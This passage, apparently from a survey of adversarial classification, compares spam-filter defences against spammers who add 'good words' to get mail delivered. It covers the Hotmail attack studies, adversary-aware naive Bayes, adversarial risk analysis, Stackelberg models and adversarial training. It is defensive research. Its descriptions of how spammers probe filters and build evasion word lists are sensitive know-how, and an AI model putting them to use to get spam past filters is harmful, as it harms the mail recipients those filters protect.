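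These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start. The attack first needs two messages that differ by a single word, one blocked and one delivered. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the spammer found no such pair. At this stage the spammer could only swap words in the body, and other features, such as those based on the headers, sometimes determined the filter's decision whatever the body contained. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get round this by changing the subject line or starting from different messages. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

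The number of tests is a more serious obstacle. Disguising one advertisement took a median of 261,000 messages, and the longest naive Bayes run took nearly 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and did not try to minimise the number of tests. Many of the disguises would also have exceeded the 2004 spammer's budget of 20.

### One word list for many messages

A spammer can look for words that help any spam get through, so that the same tests serve many messages. In their companion study of word insertion, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail training data to see how many such words a spammer needs. They scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam delivered.

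| Spammer's method | Words for naive Bayes (tests) | Words for maximum entropy (tests) |
|---|---|---|
| guess good words without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| keep the first words that work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| search for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

To guess without any tests, the spammer compares how often words occur in ordinary English and in spam, and picks those with the highest ratio of English to spam frequency. Both kinds of text are easy to get. The ratio is close to what a naive Bayes filter calculates, so the spammer is in effect training a rough copy of the filter on substitute data. The substitute data does not have to be very similar to the filter's own, since the list of 112 words came from Reuters news articles published in 1987 and worked against a filter trained on mail from 2004.

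However, 112 and 149 are the best results from four collections of English text, and the best collection was different for each filter. With the Reuters list, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but would have needed 735 against the maximum entropy filter. With the list from Usenet messages, a spammer needed 149 words against the maximum entropy filter but 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer who cannot run tests has no way of knowing which list to use.

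A spammer who can test messages against the filter starts with one that it only just blocks and adds one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. In over 60% of runs, the spammer found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 tests. To find the strongest ones, the spammer also collects words that count as evidence of spam and adds one to the message alongside each good word. A good word that still gets the message through must outweigh the bad one.

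Testing helped spammers more against the maximum entropy filter than against the naive Bayes filter, although the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam before the attack. Adding its strongest good word moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter. The average good word had about the same weight in both, so a spammer who guesses will probably miss the maximum entropy filter's few very strong words, which testing can find.

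The word counts in the table are estimates from average weights, but Lowd and Meek also added words to actual spam. They added words at random from a list of 1,000 good words until the message got through or had 100 extra words. With words from the quicker search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam, and with the strongest words it blocked 87% less. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list, until Lowd and Meek retrained it.

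The thresholds in both studies were low enough that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek attribute part of this rate to labelling mistakes. Raising the threshold would block less legitimate mail but make the spammer's task easier. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% rate, they found the filters more vulnerable.

Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users because they had few labelled messages from each. Anyone could open a Hotmail account and test a shared filter. Testing the lecturer's personal filter would require access to the lecturer's mailbox, and general English text is a poor guide to one person's good words. Lowd and Meek also consider 100,000 tests a reasonable number for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

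### What uncertainty costs the spammer

A filter's owner can try to keep the spammer uncertain by making the filter's decisions partly random. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would help much, since a spammer can repeat the tests and average the results. But randomness does hurt a spammer who cannot run tests. Biggio, Fumera and Roli calculated by how much in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, using the 2004 model of the contest.

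In one example, a delivered message is worth 5 to the spammer, and the filter uses one of two equally likely rules. A disguise that costs 3 gets past only the first rule, and one that costs 6 gets past both. A spammer who knows the filter is using the first rule can choose the 3-point disguise and gain 2. A spammer who doesn't know which rule is in use expects to lose 0.5 with that disguise and 1 with the other, so the spammer sends the message unaltered and the filter blocks it.

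Another experiment simulated attacks on SpamAssassin, which adds up the scores of 619 rules, using 100 alternative sets of weights computed for those rules. The filter missed 0.97% of spam on average when the spammer altered nothing, 19.55% when the spammer knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew all 100 sets but not which one applied. Hiding the choice of set therefore prevented a little under half of the increase in missed spam.

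Biggio and colleagues did not alter any real messages. They assumed that the spammer could lower any rule's score at a cost equal to the reduction, which makes the spammer more flexible than a real one. Even their uncertain spammer knew every possible set of weights and how likely each one was. The loss could be larger for a spammer who knows less, or smaller for one who can test the filter.

### Strong attacks with unexpected words

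The assumption that the spammer knows everything about the filter therefore exaggerates the spammer's strength less than it first seems to. On a shared filter, a spammer who doesn't know the weights can use public text and a few thousand test messages to get half of the blocked spam delivered. This supports the 2004 argument that a rough guess is often good enough, at least for damaging the standard filter.

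The adversary-aware filter, however, depends on the spammer choosing particular words. Its owner predicts one disguise for each message, but a spammer who doesn't know the weights could arrive at many different ones. The words in a guessed list depend on which text the spammer compares with spam. The quicker search keeps whichever good words it tests first, and the method for disguising a single message can produce different results depending on the legitimate message it starts from.

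Neither Hotmail study tested an adversary-aware filter. Lowd and Meek wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the 2004 approach works against "imperfect yet tenacious adversaries". Their theorems do not apply to that approach, because its corrected filter is no longer linear.

In the lecturer's mailbox, a spammer might try "meeting" first, see the message arrive and stop testing. "Meeting" costs 0.7 and the optimal disguise, "thesis", costs 0.6, so the spammer is within 17% of the optimum, as close as the typical disguise in the Hotmail study. But the owner predicted "thesis", so the adversary-aware filter does not correct for "meeting".

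## When the spammer does not do what the filter predicts

A spammer who adds "meeting" instead of "thesis" pays 0.1 more than necessary and gets nearly all the spam delivered. Messages with "offer" and "meeting" make up 78.4% of spam, but the adversary-aware filter still uses the old figure of 3.92%, which gives odds of 1.12. The filter blocks only the spam that contained "offer" and "thesis" from the start, 1.5% of the total. If the spammer had added "thesis" as predicted, the filter would have caught 76.0%.

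The filter also catches just 1.5% if the spammer changes nothing at all, although the standard filter would then have caught 74.5%.

### Why unaltered spam gets through

The failure on unaltered spam follows from the correction formula, which sets the corrected spam probability to 0 for any message that the standard filter blocks and that a spammer could disguise for less than 20. If such a message arrives undisguised, the adversary-aware filter delivers it, even if its words put the odds of spam at a million to one. The owner has in effect reasoned that a spammer would have disguised the message, so whoever sent it is not a spammer.

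This follows from the formula but was not measured, since the 2004 tests never included such messages. On Ling-Spam at a penalty of 10, the adversary-aware filter would have delivered all 387 spam messages that the standard filter blocked, if they had arrived unmodified.

Disguises that differ from the predicted one get through for another reason. They pass the standard filter, and the correction adds nothing to their spam probability because the owner does not expect anyone to use them. The same is true of disguises with more words than necessary. If the spammer adds both "thesis" and "meeting", the message has odds of 0.05 under either filter. Real spammers often added more words than they needed. For example, Graham-Cumming found a news report about arms inspections inside a bogus HTML tag, and it was surely longer than it needed to be.

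Dalvi and colleagues knew that spammers make poor choices. They did not look for an equilibrium, partly because equilibrium strategies assume an opponent who plays optimally, which they called "highly unrealistic in our case". Yet their own third assumption also requires the spammer to play optimally. They listed imprecise knowledge and suboptimal spammers among problems for future work.

### A probability for each possible change

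Naveiro and colleagues took up both problems. In their version the owner does not name one disguise for each message, but gives every possible change a probability:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) × P(x → x′)

P(x → x′) is the owner's probability that a spammer who starts with x will send x′, where x and x′ may be the same. The 2004 rule is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

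Suppose the lecturer thinks a spammer with an "offer" message will add "thesis" with probability 0.4, add "meeting" with probability 0.3, and change nothing with probability 0.3. All other spam arrives as written.

| Words in the message | Expected share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Corrected odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| offer | 0.3 × 74.48% = 22.34% | 3.5% | 6.38 |
| offer, thesis | 1.52% + 0.4 × 74.48% = 31.31% | 1.5% | 20.87 |
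| offer, meeting | 3.92% + 0.3 × 74.48% = 26.26% | 3.5% | 7.50 |

All three exceed the threshold of 5.5, so the filter blocks all three. It no longer matters which version the spammer sends:

| Filter | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam blocked if "thesis" is added | Spam blocked if "meeting" is added | Spam blocked if unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 74.5% |
| adversary-aware, one prediction | 1.5% | 76.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
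| adversary-aware, three probabilities | 8.5% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

The probabilities can also represent a mixture of spammers. A mailbox receives spam from many senders, some of whom will never have thought about the filter. The calculation is the same if 40% of the "offer" messages come with "thesis", 30% come with "meeting" and 30% are unaltered.

But the filter now blocks 8.5% of legitimate mail, more than five times as much as with a single prediction. Its average utility is 0.33 whichever version the spammer sends. The filter with one prediction averages 0.68 when the prediction is right and −0.07 when it is wrong, so it does better overall only if the prediction is right more than about 54% of the time.

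### How much uncertainty the filter can cover

Spreading the probabilities does not always protect the filter. If the lecturer had put 0.8 on "thesis" and 0.1 on each of the other possibilities, the odds would be 2.13 for "offer" alone and 3.25 for "offer, meeting". The filter would deliver both messages, as it would if the lecturer had been certain of "thesis". It would block the unaltered message only if the lecturer put at least 0.26 on the spammer changing nothing, and "offer, meeting" only if the lecturer put at least 0.21 on the spammer adding "meeting".

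The filter also misses changes that the owner left out. With the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a spammer who adds both good words still gets through. The lecturer could include that change, and a probability of 0.11 would be enough to block it. But because the filter would then guard against every possible addition of good words, it would no longer use them as evidence and would block every message that contains "offer". It would catch 80% of spam, block 10% of legitimate mail and have an average utility of 0.25.

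Filters that use more words can tolerate more uncertainty about what the spammer will do. To block an unaltered message, the owner must have given the spammer's leaving it unaltered a probability of at least the threshold divided by the message's original odds. With odds of 21.28 that is 5.5 / 21.28 = 0.26, but with odds of 2,000 it is under 0.003. For a disguise that adds one word found in 30% of legitimate mail, it is about 0.001. An owner whose filter uses hundreds of words can therefore spread the prediction over several hundred possible changes and still block the most obvious spam. The filter is much less reliable against spam just above the threshold, since even a little doubt about the disguise brings its odds below 5.5.

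### Simulating spammers

The lecturer's three probabilities were guesses. Naveiro and colleagues calculate theirs with adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising one side in a conflict. Because the owner does not know what the spammer wants or believes, the method treats the spammer's decision as random and calculates the probability of each outcome. Neither side has to know the other's utilities. According to Naveiro and colleagues, only one earlier study had tried to relax the assumption of shared knowledge, and it dealt with regression (predicting numbers), not classification.

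For each message that the spammer might have started from, the computer does the following:

1. It draws a spammer at random, with a value for getting a message through, a loss if the filter blocks it, a cost per added word and an appetite for risk.
2. For every change this spammer could make, it draws a belief b, the spammer's estimate of the chance that the filter will block the result.
3. It picks the change with the highest expected utility, b × U(blocked) + (1 − b) × U(delivered).
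4. It repeats this many times, 1,000 in the experiments. The share of simulated spammers who pick a change is the probability of that change.

The utilities have the form exp(ρ × (gain − cost)). The exponential makes the simulated spammers risk-seeking because it raises the value of large gains more than that of small ones, and ρ sets the strength of this preference.

Utilities are fairly easy to guess, since a rough average and a spread are enough. The belief b is harder to guess, because what a spammer expects from the filter depends on what the spammer thinks the owner expects, which depends on what the spammer thinks the owner believes about the spammer, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest continuing until no more information is available, but in their experiments they stop after the first step. They centre b on the probability of spam that an owner aware of the attack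 would assign to the altered message. To get this probability, they add up the probabilities of all the spam messages that could have become this one, as if every one of them had, and compare the total with the probability that the message is legitimate.

These spammers differ from the one in the 2004 model, who assumes the filter does not account for any attack. They allow for a filter that already treats added words as suspicious, although they do not plan against its exact rules.

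The setting k, between 0 and 1, controls how far b can vary from its centre. When k is near 0, the owner is almost sure what the spammer believes. When k is 1, the beliefs are spread as widely as possible without bunching at the extremes, where the spammer would be nearly certain of being blocked or of getting through.

### The Spambase experiment

The main test used Spambase and let the spammer add at most one of the 54 words. In each of the 100 random splits, Naveiro and colleagues trained the filters on three quarters of the messages and tested them on the rest. The spammer gained 5 for a delivered message, lost 5 for a blocked one and lost 0.5 for adding a word. As a worst case, the spammer knew the true chance that each altered message would be blocked.

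The filter did not know these numbers, but its guesses centred on them. It drew the cost of a word from between 0.4 and 0.6, and the gain and the loss from narrow ranges around 5. With k at 0.1 and both kinds of error counted equally, the averages were:

| Filter, on attacked mail | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| corrected with probabilities | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

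(The published table has 0.680 where 6.8% stands above. This must be a misprint for 0.068, because 39% of the messages are spam, and a filter that blocked 68% of legitimate mail and missed half the spam would have an accuracy of about 39%.)

Adding one word was enough to get half of the spam past the standard filter. The corrected filter missed about a third as much spam as the standard filter and blocked less legitimate mail. In the lecturer's mailbox, by contrast, spreading the probabilities made false positives much more common. But the Spambase owner was less uncertain, because the guesses about costs and gains were nearly exact and the simulated spammers had little reason to leave a message unaltered.

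Naveiro and colleagues then raised k from 0.01 to 0.9. Both kinds of error became more common as the owner's uncertainty grew, as the lecturer's example suggests, because a filter that prepares for more disguises has to treat more legitimate messages as suspicious. Performance declined only modestly, and they report an overall accuracy above 90%. They ran the same tests with penalties of 2, 5 and 10 for blocking a legitimate message. The standard filter did worse under attack as the penalty rose, because a higher penalty raises its threshold and gives more weight to the legitimate mail it blocks.

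### Against a filter that assumes full knowledge

So far the owner's guesses had been right on average. The next experiment compared the filter with probabilities to one that assumes full knowledge, against a spammer whose beliefs differ from the expected ones. The full-knowledge filter uses a single value for the spammer's belief about being blocked. The other filter uses a range around that value, with k setting its width. The spammer's actual beliefs deviated from the value at random, and Naveiro and colleagues varied the maximum size of these deviations.

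When the spammer deviated slightly from the predicted behaviour, the full-knowledge filter and the filter with probabilities were about equally accurate if the owner's range of uncertainty was narrow. If the range was wide, the filter with probabilities was less accurate, because its owner had prepared for behaviour that did not occur. With large deviations, the full-knowledge filter lost accuracy, while the filter with probabilities remained accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 89% for every combination of the owner's uncertainty and the spammer's deviation, and it was always more accurate than the standard filter.

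The test may have favoured the filter with probabilities, because the spammer's beliefs came from the same kind of distribution that this filter assumed. Naveiro and colleagues raised this objection and repeated the experiment with deviations spread evenly over an interval, which neither filter assumed. The filter with probabilities was again more robust, and its accuracy stayed above 87%.

These results support the use of probabilities, but the simulated deviations were easy on the filter. The computer drew a new deviation for each message, so the spammer's errors scattered around the value that the filter's owner had assumed. Real spammers probably have habits. A spammer who always copies words from the same list makes the same unexpected choice in every message, and a filter that considers this choice unlikely will miss all of that spam. The spammer in the test also followed the rules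 otherwise, adding at most one word from the filter's own list of 54.

### Two added words and the computing time

Letting the spammer add two words makes the calculation much longer, and the spammer in the 2004 paper could add nearly 20. Suppose an incoming message contains 20 of the 54 words. If the spammer added at most one, there are 21 possible originals: the message itself and the 20 versions with one word removed. For each original, 1,000 simulated spammers each compare 35 or 36 options, for a total of about 755,000 comparisons. If the spammer may have added two words, there are 211 possible originals with up to 667 options each, and the total is about 140 million.

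Naveiro and colleagues speed up the filter by sampling only some of the possible originals and stopping early when they can. In the one-word test, sampling half of the originals reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. The median speed doubled, and the average speed-up was more than fivefold because some messages needed only a few samples. Sampling a tenth was too little, as accuracy fell to 84.1% and the filter missed 37% of the spam. In a separate test, dividing the work among the cores of a 16-core processor made the filter nearly five times as fast.

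By sampling half of the originals, they could run the two-word attack on three collections, including Enron-Spam, which combines Enron employees' mail with spam.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | standard | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase | corrected | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | standard | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
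| Enron-Spam | corrected | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | standard | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | corrected | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

Adding two words got every spam message in Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam past the standard filter. The correction recovered most of the loss in all three collections, and on Spambase it worked about as well against two added words as against one.

The results for legitimate mail are less encouraging, since no one would use a filter that blocks 13.2% of it. Even on Ling-Spam the corrected filter blocked 3.9%, whereas the 2004 filter blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages when the spammer added words. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2004 tests set the penalty for a blocked legitimate message at 10 or more. The two-word test probably counted both errors equally, as the one-word test did, because the standard filter blocked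 almost the same share of legitimate mail on Spambase in both tests. With a higher penalty, the corrected filter would have blocked fewer legitimate messages and let more spam through.

### Other classifiers

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, so it learns how probable each message x is within spam, P(x | spam), and within legitimate mail. The correction needs these probabilities. Discriminative classifiers, such as logistic regression and most neural networks, learn the probability of spam directly from a message's features, so they have no P(x | spam) to correct.

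Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, attacked four classifiers trained on Spambase: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They used the results to show that a classifier can suffer a severe loss of accuracy if its owner ignores the attacker. Their framework covers both generative and discriminative classifiers. For discriminative classifiers, the owner samples possible original messages, as in the method of Gallego and colleagues. A classifier that gives only a verdict, such as a support vector machine, first needs a step that converts its output into a probability.

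The broader framework also brings back part of the original problem, because Rios Insua and colleagues assume that the attacker will at least try to modify every malicious example and that attacks cost almost nothing. These assumptions suit an automated attack on an image classifier, but they give little weight to the spammer who sends messages unaltered, the one that the 2004 filter handles worst. In the lecturer's mailbox, the filter blocks the unaltered message only because the lecturer thought there was a 30% chance that the spammer would leave it unchanged.

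Computing time remains the main obstacle. In the 2024 version of *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the attacker for each incoming example only when the problem is small enough, and moving the work to the training stage when it is large. They do this through adversarial training, which fits the classifier to training examples altered as an attacker might alter them. The altered examples usually contain the most damaging change within some limit, whereas adversarial risk analysis calls for drawing the changes from the classifier owner's uncertain beliefs about the attacker. The same group extended its approach to models that predict numbers in *A framework for robustifying linear regression models against adversarial manipulations* (2024).

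A filter trained this way can judge new mail as quickly as an ordinary one. But its owner has to decide before training which changes spammers are likely to make, and if spammers behave differently, the owner has to correct the probabilities and retrain the filter. In the lecturer's version, the owner could change the probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at any time, and the new values would apply to the next message.

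## What happens after the first round

In all the tests described so far, the filter's owner moves last. A real spammer who sees that a disguise has stopped working will try something else.

In the lecturer's mailbox, the adversary-aware filter blocks only the message with "offer" and "thesis", so the spammer stops adding "thesis". The spammer must also add "meeting", at a cost of 0.7, to the 1.52% of spam that contained both words from the start. All the spam then gets through. The owner can correct the filter again, but the best filter against this new spam blocks just "offer", as the standard filter did. The spammer then goes back to adding "thesis", which returns both sides to where they started.

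| Latest move | Filter blocks | Most spam arrives as | Spam blocked | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spammer adds "thesis" | offer | offer, thesis | 0% | −0.19 |
| owner corrects the filter | offer, thesis | offer, thesis | 76.0% | 0.68 |
| spammer stops adding it | offer, thesis | offer | 0% | −0.08 |
| owner corrects the filter again | offer | offer | 74.5% | 0.55 |

### Why the 2004 work stops at one round

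In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The lecturer's mailbox has no such equilibrium as long as both sides use fixed rules. If the filter delivers any version of the "offer" message, the spammer will use that version, and the owner will want to block it. If the filter blocks every version, the spammer gains nothing by adding words and stops, so the owner will want to deliver the versions with good words again.

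There is an equilibrium if both sides may randomise. The filter always blocks "offer" alone, and it blocks "offer, thesis" 97% of the time, "offer, meeting" 96.5% and the message with all three words 93.5%. At these rates, the spammer's expected gain from each disguise equals its cost. Adding "thesis", for example, costs 0.6 and gives a 3% chance of gaining 20. The spammer leaves more than half of the "offer" spam unaltered and spreads the rest so that each disguised version has odds of exactly 5.5, where blocking and delivering are equally good for the owner. The filter's average utility is then 0.25, less than half the standard filter's utility when nobody attacks it.

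Dalvi and colleagues state that the game always has a Nash equilibrium in the special case where the spammer can either turn a given message into another at a cost of 1 or cannot do it at all. The equilibrium can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages (Theorem 2.1), though they omit the proof for lack of space. With a finite list of words, Nash's general theorem already guarantees an equilibrium if both sides may randomise, so the useful part of the result is the computing time. It helps little in practice, because 500 words allow 2^500 messages and the calculation needs the exact probability of each one, which neither side knows.

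For general costs, the computation is much harder still. A filter assigns a decision to every possible message, so n words allow 2^(2^n) different filters. That is 256 for the lecturer's three words and about 10^308 for ten. The spammer also has many possible plans, 4,096 in the lecturer's case even if he can only add words. The best general methods that Dalvi and colleagues knew of take time exponential in the number of strategies, and therefore triply exponential in the number of words. A correlated equilibrium, in which both sides may act on a shared random signal, is easier to compute but still takes doubly exponential time.

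Their other reason, already mentioned, is that real spammers don't play optimally, and standard game theory gives no guidance against such opponents. In the lecturer's equilibrium, for example, the randomised filter protects the owner from a clever spammer, but against one who never alters anything its average utility is only 0.26, while the standard filter would have 0.55.

### The repeated experiment

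The 2004 paper does include one short experiment with many rounds, on Ling-Spam with added words. Each round goes like this:

1. The spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on the decisions that the owner's filter made in the previous round.
2. The spammer computes the cheapest disguises against this model and applies them to the original test messages.
3. The owner, who knows the spammer's model, corrects for those disguises and classifies the mail.

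In every round, the adversary-aware filter did significantly better than the naive Bayes model that the spammer had just attacked, with the largest difference at a penalty of 1,000. But the filter's utility kept alternating between two values, which surprised Dalvi and colleagues until they looked at individual words.

A good word loses its value to spammers when they use it and regains it when they stop. "Thesis" starts in 2% of the lecturer's spam and 30% of the legitimate mail, with a weight of −2.71. After the first attack it is in 76.5% of the spam, and a naive Bayes model trained on that mail, assuming correct labels, gives it a weight of +0.94. The absence of "thesis" is now evidence of legitimate mail, so a message with only "offer" has log odds of 1.63, just under the threshold of 1.70. The spammer therefore sends that message unaltered. "Thesis" falls back to 2% of spam, the next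 model gives it a weight of −2.71 again, and the spammer returns to it.

Training the model on both rounds together would break this pattern. "Thesis" would then appear in 39% of the spam and get a weight of about +0.27, so the spammer would add "meeting" instead. The regular swing is thus partly a product of the experiment's design, in which each new model is trained only on the latest round and the spammer can only add words.

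The experiment also assumes that the spammer always treats the filter as a naive Bayes model, although it stops being one after the first correction. Dalvi and colleagues defend this by showing that the naive Bayes models fitted to imitate the corrected filters performed almost as well as those filters, so the spammer was not attacking a much weaker opponent. In the lecturer's mailbox, the fitted model and the filter make the same decision on all eight messages. With a vocabulary of hundreds of words, though, two filters can have similar error rates on the mail that arrived and still disagree about messages that nobody sent in that round, and a spammer would want to find the messages on which they disagree.

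The order of play is a more serious problem. The filter's owner learns exactly which model the spammer has fitted and always responds to it before errors are counted, so the adversary-aware filter never faces a spammer who has prepared for it. It is the best filter only against a spammer who ignores the correction. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the 2004 method as the first two steps of a longer exchange of best responses. The first item on Dalvi and colleagues' own list of future work is a spammer who takes the corrected filter into account, then a filter that takes that spammer into account, and so on. They considered it a key open question how far this could be worked out analytically.

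### A spammer who expects the filter to adapt

One way to cut the chain short is to let one side commit to a strategy in the knowledge that the other will see it and respond. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, make the spammer the leader. The spammer chooses a transformation T of the spam, and the owner then fits the best filter to the transformed mail. That is the same order as in 2004, except that this spammer foresees the new filter and picks the transformation that will still pay after the owner has installed it:

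choose T to maximise W(T) = expected profit from transformed spam that passes the best filter against T

The owner cannot control T but decides beforehand which features to measure. The equilibrium shows how well each choice of features will work in the long run.

In the simplest spam example, the filter uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as a blacklisted address, which occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Spam makes up 80% of all messages. If blocking a legitimate message is three times as bad as missing a spam message, the spammer removes the feature from 59% of the spam that has it, and 67.5% of all spam gets through. Removing it from any more would lead the filter to block all mail. If blocking a legitimate message is six times as bad, the spammer removes the feature from 81% of the spam that has it, and the filter owner's best response is to deliver all mail, which makes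 the filter useless.

The same reversal appears with numerical features. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three, each following a bell curve in both classes. The initial error rates below follow from their curves, assuming equal numbers of good and bad items.

| Feature | Penalty for changing it | Error rate at first | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
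| 3 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature separates the classes best until someone attacks it, after which it separates them worst. The first is so hard to change that its error rate stays the same, but the second, with a moderate penalty, still gives the best filter.

A larger simulation with 25 yes-or-no features computed approximate equilibria for all 2,300 sets of three, with error rates ranging from 5% to 51%. One feature occurred in 99% of spam and only 1% of legitimate mail but carried a light penalty, and it was in six of the ten worst sets. Another occurred in 99% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail but carried the heaviest penalty, and it was in all ten of the best sets. An owner who selects words by how much they improve a filter on unaltered mail, as Dalvi and colleagues did, could still pick features like the first.

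Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also tried the method on 5,850 loan applications to the online lender Lending Club. A naive Bayes classifier separated good applications from bad with 89.95% accuracy before any manipulation. Accuracy fell to about 61% when applicants could falsify everything at no cost. It was 72.28% when improving any of five financial attributes by one level cost $500, and similar when it cost $300, $400 or $600. The researchers conclude that the lender need not prepare for the worst case. The initial accuracy is hard to trust, because the company had removed many of the "bad" applications for various reasons and the researchers then altered them to look worse, for example by cutting the stated income to a third.

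For all but the smallest problems, the method approximates the equilibrium by working one feature at a time. In one test with two features, it predicted an error rate of 3.4% where the exact equilibrium had 5.6%, so an owner who relied on it would have overestimated the filter's accuracy.

### A filter chosen in the knowledge that the spammer will respond

Li and Vorobeychik reverse the roles. The owner publishes a filter, and each spammer then looks for the cheapest disguise, as in the 2004 model, but against the filter actually in use. The filter is linear, with a list of weights w, and training chooses the weights so as to

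minimise Σ loss(legitimate message) + Σ loss(spam message after the spammer's best response to w) + δ × Σ |w_i|

The loss on a message grows as its score moves to the wrong side of the threshold. The last term keeps the weights small and sets many of them to zero. The middle term makes the problem hard because every change in the weights may change what the spammers send.

For yes-or-no features, Li and Vorobeychik write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is 0 or 1 records whether a given spammer uses a given disguise, and the constraints force each spammer to use the easiest disguise that gets past the filter. The full program would need constraints for every spam message and every possible disguise. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, an earlier version of the work, reduces the program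 in two ways. It groups the spam into 100 clusters and treats each as one spammer. It also starts with a few random disguises, solves the program, adds the disguises that spammers would use against the resulting filter, and solves it again, repeating until no new disguises appear.

The method made clearly fewer errors under attack than a support vector machine and two versions of an earlier leader-follower method by Brückner and Scheffer. This held on Enron mail, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements. Between 80 and 100 clusters were enough for nearly the best result. But the simulated spammers in the main comparison were weak. They were limited to 5 test messages and 5 cost units, or 10 messages and 20 units, whereas the spammers in the Hotmail studies sent thousands of test messages.

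The same experiments showed a risk in using short word lists. Filters usually drop words that add little, to avoid learning accidental patterns in the training data. When Li and Vorobeychik attacked filters with different numbers of words, the best number was higher than without an attack, because a spammer facing a short list can more easily find a substitute that isn't on it. They found this effect for naive Bayes, neural networks and two kinds of support vector machine. Their leader-follower filter accordingly used more words as the spammers' test budget grew.

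By 2018 they conceded that the integer program could handle only dozens of features. Their alternative, RAD, handles thousands and works with any learning method. It trains a filter, computes how the spammers would respond, adds the disguised messages to the training data as spam, and repeats this until it finds no new messages, typically after 5 to 20 repetitions. The training data then includes the spammers' best responses to the final filter, so the remaining training loss is an upper limit on the loss that the best possible filter would suffer under attack. This guarantee depends on finding the spammers' true best responses, but in practice RAD uses an approximate search, and a real spammer may find better ones. The 2018 paper reports that RAD also performed well when attackers behaved differently than assumed.

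In the lecturer's mailbox, if the owner has to move first, the best fixed filter blocks every message containing "offer". Its average utility is 0.25, the same as at the equilibrium. The adversary-aware filter therefore achieves 0.68 only until the spammer adapts to the correction.

### The worst change and the cheapest one

Adversarial training uses a simpler model of the opponent, who makes the most damaging change within a fixed limit:

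minimise the average over examples of [maximum over allowed changes of loss(changed example)]

In adversarial training, the opponent's gain is the classifier's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The spammer in the 2004 model, by contrast, loses some utility with each change and stops as soon as the message passes the filter. If the limit allows ten good words, adversarial training prepares the classifier for a spammer who adds all ten, even when one would be enough.

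If a linear filter still blocks a message after the spammer has added the ten strongest good words, it also blocks every version with fewer of them, including the unaltered message. The 2004 filter has no such safety margin and is weakest against unaltered spam. However, preparing for ten added words makes a filter less accurate on everything else. In the lecturer's case, a limit of two added words would again lead to the filter that blocks every message with "offer".

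*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured this loss of accuracy for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. An ordinary classifier was right on 93.1% of unaltered pictures and an adversarially trained one on 79.8%. Under the attack it had trained for, the adversarially trained classifier was right 45.5% of the time. It was right 69.9% of the time on average against opponents who gained only if it mistook a picture for one particular wrong class, and 58.5% of the time against opponents with three such classes. It had given up accuracy to defend against mistakes that these opponents did not want to cause.

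Ehrenberg and colleagues instead train against a set of opponents with different aims. If the set includes every possible aim, this is the same as adversarial training, and if it is empty, it is ordinary training. A smaller set preserves more accuracy on unaltered pictures but fails if the real opponent's aim is not in the set. The owner of a spam filter faces a similar choice when deciding how many disguises to prepare for. However, their method puts no penalty on changes within the limit, so it has no counterpart to the spammer's search for the disguise with the smallest penalty.

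### Randomised thresholds

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, return to the equilibrium itself and find a model in which they can compute it. An attacker chooses among attacks v with different rewards R(v) and loses c_d if the defender detects the attack:

attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d if detected, or R(v) if not

The defender's payoff is the negative of this, minus a penalty for false alarms. The game is therefore not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts the defender without helping the attacker. But the attacker's choice does not affect the number of false alarms. Dritsoula and colleagues use this fact to show that the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, which is much easier to solve.

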